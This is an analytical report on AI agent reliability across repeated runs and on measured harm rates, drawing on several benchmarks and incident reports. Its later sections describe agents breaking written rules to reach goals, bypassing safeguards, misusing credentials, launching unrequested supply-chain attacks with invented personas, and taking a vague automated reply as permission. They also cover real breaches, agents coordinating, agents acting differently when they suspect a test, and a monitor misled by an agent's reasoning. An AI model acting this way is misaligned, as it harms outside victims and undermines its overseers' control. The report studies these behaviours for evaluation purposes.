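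In the study's best-known figure, Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted drifting runs, the third with the lowest scores three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs. The estimate comes from a statistical model, which assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do.

A real restart is another attempt by the same agent, so it may drift too. Runs in the mixed sets succeeded about 49% of the time overall, so a fresh attempt would probably gain about 4 or 5 points rather than 9. The monitor would also have to detect when a run was three quarters finished, and it would need a list of the tools usually used in earlier successes on the same task. This might be practical for a company that handles the same kind of request every day, but it wouldn't be for a new task.

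### Success rates from five minutes to two hours

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a benchmark to study the effect of task length directly. Its 396 tasks are split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and equally among four lengths. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the average success rate for a few models in the plainer scaffold.

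| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the decline was uneven, and Llama did better on the longest tasks than on medium-length ones. The decline also varied with the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This suggests that the number of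 steps matters more than the time a person would need.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it, but the evidence for this is mixed. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as about four short tasks in a row, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this gives 33%, and the actual rate was 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, had a predicted rate of 74% and an actual rate of 85%. The stronger models seem to recover from some of their errors, or else the longer tasks are easier per step.

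Keeping notes did not help agents recover from errors. The second scaffold let agents write notes, which the software showed them again at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, six models did worse with notes, and the other four did about the same. The experiment limited the steps and text in each run, so writing and rereading notes left less room for the task. Agents with larger limits might benefit more.

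### What counts as a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict what it has already seen or invent the results of tool calls. They measured how varied the agent's last five tool calls were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂(p),

where p is the share of the five calls that went to each tool. The entropy is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 if they use five different ones. A run counts as a meltdown if H rises above 1.711 and is also higher than it was five steps earlier.

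By this definition, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. No other model exceeded 4% on tasks of any length. These two were also among the most successful models, which Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. They suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies that sometimes end in a meltdown. They describe these as frontier models, but they tested only open models and none of the leading commercial systems.

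The definition of a meltdown provides a simpler explanation. Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52, and over four tools at most 1.92, so an agent crosses the threshold whenever it uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could count as having a meltdown, although competent programmers work this way. An agent that repeats the same useless call forever has an entropy of zero and would never count. The 19% is better read as the share of runs with a burst of varied tool use than as the share in which the agent broke down.

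### Splitting a long task into short ones

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short segments and starting the agent afresh for each one, which they suggest could bring the success rate on a long task close to the rate on a short one. Segmenting alone would not achieve this, because every segment still has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, and at that rate ten independent segments would all succeed only 48% of the time.

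Splitting the task into segments helps if something checks each segment before the next one begins. If the check catches every failed segment before it does lasting damage and the agent can retry once, each segment succeeds 99.5% of the time and all ten succeed 95% of the time.

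## How often current frontier agents fail when tasks are repeated

Many of the failure rates given so far are for older or smaller models. The best evidence on recent models comes from Thinkingbox, the benchmark behind the refund example. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on it, running every task 20 times. They first published the benchmark in August 2026 and later revised it.

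### 507 business workflows, 20 runs each

The tasks are set at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. At the first three, the agent mostly serves customers. At the bank and the consulting firm, it helps employees with requests such as access to software or a place on a training course. The average task takes four to nine actions, depending on the company. Li and colleagues modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real businesses but invented all the names and records.

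Each of the 18 models made 10,140 runs, and a run passed only if the final database matched the expected one. The table gives the results for six models. The last column is the failure rate on tasks that the agent passed at least once, calculated as 1 − (pass@1 / pass@20).

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Failure rate on tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 16% |
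| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 56.2% | 43% |

Opus 5 fails a third of all runs. Some of those failures are on tasks it never completes, so the last column is closer to a residual failure rate. On tasks it has shown it can do, Opus 5 still fails about one run in six, and Kimi-K3, the strongest open model in the test, fails nearly two in five.

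Success rates vary widely between companies. Opus 5 succeeds in 81% of runs at the shop but only 50% at the hotel group, where GPT-5.4 does best with 68%. The 14 models in the main comparison average 59% at the shop and 33% at the insurer. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with the standard procedures of online shops.

### Why accuracy and reliability rank agents differently

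GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often in a single run, but Astra's pass^20 is more than twice as high because tasks that an agent completes only some of the time count for almost nothing in pass^20. A task with θ = 0.6 counts for 0.6 in pass@1 and for 0.00004 in pass^20.

About 78% of Astra's successful runs were on tasks it passed all 20 times, compared with 23% for Kimi-K3. So a tester who saw Astra succeed once on a random task could be fairly confident that it would keep succeeding, but one success by Kimi-K3 would not justify the same confidence.

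Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. Its pass@1 is 25 points lower than Kimi-K3's, yet it passed 70 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 is ahead on the published pass^20 only because the plug-in formula gives partial credit for tasks with one or two failures.

A company that can reliably check each attempt could therefore complete 94% of these tasks by rerunning Kimi-K3 after each failed attempt. Opus 5 or Astra would be safer for refunds that take effect immediately.

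The top of the pass@1 ranking is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are 63–70% and 62–69%, so either could be ahead on other tasks of this kind. Their pass^20 intervals, 43–52% and 27–35%, do not overlap.

Pass@1 for OpenAI's models fell from 65% for GPT-5.4 to 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58% for Astra. The failure rate on tasks that a model passed at least once was about 28% for the first two models and 18% for Astra. Astra completed fewer different tasks than its predecessors but was more reliable on those it could do.

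### What could distort the Thinkingbox results

The grader accepts only one final database state for each task. An agent that issues the right refund but leaves the support ticket with the wrong status fails, although the customer might never notice. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one defensible outcome, but they may have missed some. An agent that consistently reads a policy differently from the people who wrote it would fail such a task every time. This might explain some of the 29% of tasks that Astra never passed.

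On 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader also ignores the agent's final message, so an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false about it and still pass.

Technical breakdowns also count as failures, but they can't account for most of the failed runs. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that the agent had finished normally with a closing message in 85% of them. At most 15% of those failures could be crashes, and probably fewer were, because some of the remaining runs ended with the agent asking a question. The share could be higher for an individual model.

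The settings may have lowered some models' performance. Most ran at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 4,096 tokens on each reply, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. All the models used the same scaffold rather than the ones their makers designed for them.

The simulated customer makes mistakes too. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies for claims that contradicted its instructions or had no basis in them. The models flagged 6.3%. When two people reviewed a sample, each confirmed only about half of the flagged replies, but both agreed with the models on all 60 cleared replies.

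Such mistakes were more common with some agents than others. The checkers flagged 10.4% of the replies to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Opus 5, or about 53 and 9 replies in the 1,000 conversations sampled for each agent. If half of the flagged replies were real mistakes, there were roughly 26 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus 5.

That is too few to explain much of GPT-5.4's 35% failure rate, but rare faults lower pass^20 much more. If the simulated customer's mistakes ruined 2.6% of runs on every task, an agent that made no mistakes would pass all 20 runs only 59% of the time. At 0.5%, the figure would be 90%. The mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, and not every mistake ruins a run. Even so, some of the gap in pass^20 between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 may come from the simulated customer.

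The figures for Opus 4.6 need extra caution because its pass@1 is 32% in the main results, but the paper's chart of failure rates by company implies about 38%. Li and colleagues do not claim that their 507 tasks represent business work in general, so 16% may not be the failure rate a company would see from Opus 5 in its own support department.

### Coding and engineering calculations

Agents are also inconsistent across repeated runs in other kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks written by software engineers. The agents had to answer questions about a large program, write tests for it, or reorganise its code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted each task three times.

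The last column below is pass^3 divided by pass@1, which is the chance that two more runs succeed on a task after one success.

| Model | Scaffold | pass@1 | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 38.9% | 27.1% | 70% |
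| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |

Codex and Claude Code are the model makers' own scaffolds, while mini-SWE-agent is a minimal one that only lets the model run terminal commands. Codex raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 by 5.5 points, but the number of tasks the model passed all three times rose by only one. The better scaffold seems to have helped mainly on tasks that the agent still failed some of the time.

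Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader. Besides running tests on the code, Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model mark each answer against a checklist. The checklists for questions about programs have about ten items each, and an answer must satisfy all of them to pass. The researchers validated their marking, but if the model wrongly rejected even 1% of items, about one correct answer in ten to these questions would fail.

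Engineering calculations can be checked more objectively, because a program can compare the agent's numbers with a reference solution. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 tasks in finite element analysis. This method divides a structure, such as a plate or beam, into many small pieces to predict how it will bend. For each task, the model had five attempts to write a Python function from a detailed specification.

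When Claude Opus 5 wrote its code in one go, without running it, its pass@3 was 90.6% and its pass^3 was 65.9%. With a scaffold called SimpleAgent, which let it run and revise the code, these rose to 96.5% and 77.1%. Only one set of results fits the SimpleAgent figures: Opus 5 passed 13 tasks in all five runs, one task three times, two tasks twice and one task once. It therefore failed 12 of its 85 runs, or 14%, all on four tasks.

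A set-up in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it did best, with a pass@3 of 97.6% and a pass^3 of 88.8%. By the same reasoning, it passed 15 of the 17 tasks in all five runs. Its 12-point gain in pass^3 over Opus 5 with SimpleAgent amounts to two more tasks, and several of the 17 are versions of the same problem. Hamdi and colleagues rightly call the set-up exploratory.

### Two years of models at Princeton

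Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate, testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. In the version of the study published at a 2026 conference, each agent attempted each of GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks five times. The researchers also tested the reworded requests and tool faults described earlier, along with changes to data formats, such as renamed fields or dates written differently.

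After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then combined three scores with equal weight into an overall reliability score:

- Consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores described earlier.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when requests, tools or data formats change.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

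They report safety separately, so that a good average can't conceal a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference may again arise because τ-bench's fixed set of tools gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. They acknowledge that task difficulty or the testing procedure could also explain it.

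Newer agents estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but they aren't always better at identifying which tasks they failed. On GAIA, their ability to identify failures has not clearly improved, and it has declined in some of the latest models. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company therefore can't rely on most of these agents to flag the runs a person should check.

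Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, does not cover Opus 5 or Astra. The latest models it lists are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are much more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA.

The website also says the researchers have fixed problems with the GAIA tests. In earlier versions, agents could sometimes find the correct answers in a file on their own machine or on a public website, and a missing piece of software made them fail every task with a spreadsheet. Older GAIA results are therefore a poor basis for judging progress, since the leaked answers could have raised scores and the missing software could have lowered them.

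The overall reliability score is also too coarse to show how much reliability has lagged, and part of its slow progress comes from the way the score works. On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the score and has little room to rise, because all 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents, because it fails most tasks every time.

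The results for outcome consistency alone are more encouraging. The best agents seem more consistent than middling ones, though they are still far from dependable. The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard, with accuracies of 75% to 80%, also have the four highest consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. After correction for the bias of using only five runs, these scores mean that two runs of the same task end differently about 8% to 12% of the time, compared with 17% to 28% for agents with accuracies between 44% and 71%.

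### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability does not need to be measured separately if better agents are also more consistent. They grant that a perfect agent would be reliable, just as a perfectly accurate classifier is fair because it makes no errors about any group of people.

But they call the argument "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". Today's agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, as A and B do, or in how well they handle reworded requests.

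The limits on pass^k show how close to perfect an agent would have to be to score well on it. For a given pass@1, an agent like B has the lowest possible pass^20 and an agent like A has the highest.

| pass@1 | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 0.03% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

For current agents, pass^20 is worth measuring separately from accuracy. An agent with 99.9% accuracy must have a high pass^20, so measuring it would add little, but at 90% accuracy pass^20 could still vary widely. The best pass@1 on Thinkingbox is only 66.5%, and Astra and Kimi-K3 have very different values of pass^20 despite nearly equal accuracy.

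Rabanser and colleagues' other point, that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, is weaker. New benchmarks don't make a shop's refunds harder to process, so an agent could approach perfect accuracy on refunds while still failing often at harder work. More capable agents could therefore make separate reliability tests unnecessary for one job at a time. But even on Thinkingbox's retail tasks, the best agent succeeds in only 82% of runs.

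### Training on the grader's verdict

Developers can also try to train agents to be more reliable. Li and colleagues used the Thinkingbox grader for reinforcement learning on tasks that were not among the 507 test tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, and each run earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The training made the model more likely to behave as it had in the runs that scored above the average for that task.

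If all eight runs of a task end the same way, no run is better than the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the untrained model's θ on each candidate task and dropped tasks that it nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Their largest training run used 187 tasks with a θ of roughly 8% to 90%, mostly mixed tasks that the model could already complete some of the time.

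This training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%. The gain was largest on the bank tasks, at 14.5 points, and smallest on the shop tasks, at 3.9 points. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources, raised Qwen3.6-27B from 32.9% to 53.2% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 5.7% to 13.3%.

Milletarì and Kundu found that the trained Qwen3.8-27B had a higher pass^k but almost the same pass@20. This may be because the training included few tasks that the model could not do at all.

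Li and colleagues point out that the trained model beats Astra on pass@1, 60.8% to 58.3%. That lead is small compared with the standard errors of 1.7 and 2.0 points, and it does not mean the model is as reliable as Astra. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B had a pass^20 of 10.9%, which would have to more than quadruple to match Astra's 46.9%. The model was also trained and tested in the same simulated environment, so the gains might be smaller with a real company's software and customers.

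## How often capable agents cause harm

A company can't work out a harm rate from the failure rates above, because a run that fails on Thinkingbox may do no damage and a run that passes may include a violation. Tests that count harmful acts directly give mixed results for newer agents. In ordinary programming work, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol.

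### What a harm rate has to specify

An agent's harm rate depends on what the tester counts as harm. The tester might count every broken rule, including a skipped identity check that hurt nobody, or only damage to real people and property. The same agent could break a rule in a quarter of its runs and cause such damage in one run in ten thousand.

The tester also has to choose what to divide by. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists 19 unsanctioned actions by agents during 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Some runs contained several of these actions, so they occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%.

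A rate can change by many orders of magnitude depending on the denominator. In seven runs of cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic found these runs by searching its records, and later re-created one of them in a simulation.

| Harmful runs | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0000015% |
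| 6 (one case came to light later) | about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests where internet access seemed possible | 0.004% |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the simulation | repeats of that one scenario | about 80% |

None of the three figures is the chance that Claude will harm a customer. The 481 million transcripts include training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and logs of helper agents. Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and an agent without internet access can't break into another company. The 80%, by contrast, comes from a scenario that Anthropic built because a model had already caused harm in a similar one.

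A harm rate also depends on which safeguards are on. AI companies usually release their models with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and actions, but testers often switch these off to see what a model can do. The result then applies to the model alone rather than to the product customers use.

Finally, some scenarios give the agent a reason to do the harmful act. When an agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule, the measured rate is the share of these conflicts in which it breaks the rule. If it does so in 40% of conflicts, and one task in 200 contains a conflict, it breaks a rule this way in 0.2% of its tasks. To use a published rate, a company therefore needs to know how often such conflicts arise in its own work.

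### Multiplying probability by severity

To combine how often an agent breaks rules with how much it matters, Rabanser and colleagues use a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

The first term is the share of runs with a violation, and the second is the average severity of those runs. A language model reads the record of each run, lists the violations and grades them. A run's severity is that of its worst violation, which counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The agent's safety score is 1 minus the risk.

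An agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of its runs has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, the same as an agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs. Both score 0.99 for safety, although most companies would much prefer the agent with the low-severity violations.

The severity scale adds to the problem because its top grade counts only four times as much as its lowest. Suppose one agent wrongly charges a customer $20 in 4% of its runs, and another deletes a database worth $200,000 in 0.1% of its runs. The wrong charges cost an average of 80 cents per run, and the deletions cost an average of $200. But the risk formula gives the first agent 0.01 and the second 0.001, so the agent that deletes databases looks ten times safer.

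A test may also miss a rare event. An agent that deletes a database once in a thousand runs would probably complete the Princeton study's 130 τ-bench runs without deleting one, and the average harm measured would then leave out nearly all the harm it causes.

For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a separate constraint instead of averaging it into their reliability score. They point to aviation, where the US regulator's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours. A tester of agents could likewise report a rate for each level of severity, giving an upper bound for levels at which she has seen no events.

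### Fewer violations in customer service

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents followed four rules. An agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge and refund the right amounts, must verify the customer's identity, and must not let a customer persuade it to break company policy. The language model that judged the runs read each whole conversation, so it could catch a skipped identity check even when the final records were correct.

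The newest models had much lower violation rates than older ones, and each company's most capable model complied best. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. High-severity violations were rare, but Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the study's website, warns that they still occur and could be a reason not to deploy an agent.

Part of this improvement comes from better accuracy. An agent that refunds $80 instead of $60 has both failed the task and committed a violation, so an agent that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will also commit fewer violations. But an agent can skip an identity check and still complete the task. The fall in total violations is therefore good evidence that newer agents make fewer harmful mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would follow a rule that prevented them from completing the task.

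The evidence is also limited to 26 tasks at one fictional airline, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not a fully reliable judge of violations.

### Serious flags on 54,000 programming tasks

OpenAI reports a similar improvement in the system card (a document describing a model's risks and tests) for GPT-6 Astra. The company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and monitored the agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning acts against what the user or the company wants.

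The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for behaviour at severity level three or higher and Sol received 73. That is about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate is probably between 30% and 70% of Sol's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

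In one of the flagged cases, Astra used a service's credential to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. In others, it altered a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system and created users directly in a database despite the application's access controls.

Astra did not improve on Sol in every respect, as it received more flags for searching for credentials. A flag is only a monitor's judgement, so the true number of harmful acts could be higher or lower. In its system card, OpenAI also acknowledges evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently because it has recognised a test.

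In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI adds that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Such actions include unauthorised transactions, data loss and getting around controls. The claim agrees with the programming results, but OpenAI was testing its own product in both cases.

### When the goal conflicts with a rule

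Agents can complete most customer-service and programming tasks without breaking a rule, but other benchmarks make the task conflict with the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) gives agents a performance target in each of 40 workplace scenarios, which they might reach by ignoring an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has a version with an explicit demand for the result and one with only pressure to achieve it. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8% across 12 models, and most were at least 25%.

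A more recent benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tests how the rate depends on where the agent finds the rule. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university. In one type of scenario, a user asks the agent to process payments and then leaves. The finance procedure requires two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent can either break the rule to finish the job or stop and report back.

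In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule in the request, and in the other, the rule appears only in an internal document that the request points to. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without persistence. In the runs with persistence, the agent had instructions to keep going until it finished, and the scaffold sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

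| Where the agent finds the rule | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the text of the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed a sample of 98 of these violations and judged that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

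Half of the violations that appeared only with persistence happened before the scaffold had sent the agent back to work, so the instruction at the start was enough to cause them. This matters for companies because, as Lee and colleagues point out, agent developers commonly include such an instruction and prompt-writing guides recommend it.

The effect of persistence also depended on the kind of rule. Persistence raised document-rule violations by 22 points where the agent could bypass an approval or review, but by only 3 points where it could leak data, which was already the most common kind of violation.

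Models differed far more than the averages suggest. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, broke 89.7% of the document rules and GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%. GLM 5.3 is one of the stronger open models, so capable agents don't have to break rules often. Weak agents can also look safer than they are. The small model gpt-oss-20b avoided some violations only because it often used no work tools.

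Lee and colleagues ran each model only once on each task and condition, so their results can't show whether an agent that followed a rule would break it on the next run. They tested none of the leading commercial models. Their violation rates also apply only to situations designed so that the agent could not fully succeed without breaking a rule.

### Ten runs in 122

The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI reported affected real people. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. The agents had live internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers.

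Ten of the 122 runs is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14% using Wilson's method, which suits small counts. That 8% is an average across models whose rates differ widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
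| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

If AISI had tested Mythos 5 more often and the other models less, the overall rate would have been higher without any agent behaving differently.

The intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Resetting only the test machines between runs can't prevent this, because whatever an agent leaves on the internet is still there for the next one. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

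In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The test conditions encouraged some of this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Neither problem fully accounts for the results, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

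### The same kind of attack in simulation

AISI then tested for this behaviour in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Its researchers simulated the internet as well as the network, so that the agent could do no damage. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. The researchers started many runs partway through a task by giving the agent a summary of earlier work, like the summaries that long-running agents write for themselves when their context window fills up. They again switched off the classifiers.

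Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of its runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on its agents to ask before doing something risky should therefore make sure a person answers.

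The 29.2% is unlikely to apply to hacking tasks in general. A run that starts from a summary of a long, difficult task skips the early stages, in which the agent might have found a legitimate solution. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the targets weren't real. The researchers think OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

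Anthropic found the opposite trend among its own models. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the agent could solve the task only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run by the newer models, the agent first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what the models would do on the real internet.

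An agent's statement that it is in a simulation does not reliably predict its behaviour either. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript with stronger evidence added. The model acknowledged more often that it might be causing real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

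### Incidents without a denominator

The best-known incident of 2026 is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed it in July, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents from one of its internal cybersecurity tests were responsible. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security.

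The Claude incidents had real victims too. Fifteen systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. It may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking.

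These cases show that capable agents can cause serious harm without anyone asking them to. They don't give a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable runs ended without incident. The number of harmful runs is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Other companies might have similar cases that they haven't found or disclosed.

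Even a known number of agents may not give a usable rate. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, or 58%, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents exchanged messages and coordinated their work. The attack is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 1,200 separate trials, so the 58% doesn't predict how often a test of this kind will end in an attack.

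Incidents are more useful for deciding what to test. AISI based its simulations partly on its own incident, and Anthropic re-created elements of its own incidents and those of other companies. Both can now repeat a scenario many times and compare models on it. AISI warns that this approach won't find new kinds of failure, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

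### Setting, safeguards or capability

To compare these results, it helps to break down the probability that an agent causes harm by breaking a rule to reach its goal:

P(harm) = P(conflict) × P(attempt | conflict) × P(success | attempt) × P(safeguards miss it).

Harm rates from ordinary work and from tests like AISI's can differ greatly without contradicting each other. Suppose one task in 200 contains a conflict, the agent tries to break the rule in 30% of conflicts, half of its attempts would succeed without safeguards, and safeguards miss one in ten of those. The agent then causes harm in 0.0075% of tasks, or about one in 13,000. A tester who uses only tasks with a conflict and switches off the safeguards will measure a rate of 15% for the same agent, 2,000 times higher.

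The setting has a large effect on whether an agent attempts a violation. On Unfinished-Bench, with persistence, violations were about five times as common when a rule was in an internal document instead of the user's request, although the models and tasks were otherwise the same. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed with its attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. But similar changes to the evidence about whether its targets were real had little effect on Mythos 5, so clearer instructions will not make every model safe.

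Safeguards affect how much harm reaches the public, but they can't explain why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations, since both models ran without classifiers. Anthropic tested several safeguards on records of its first three incidents. The classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those for its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

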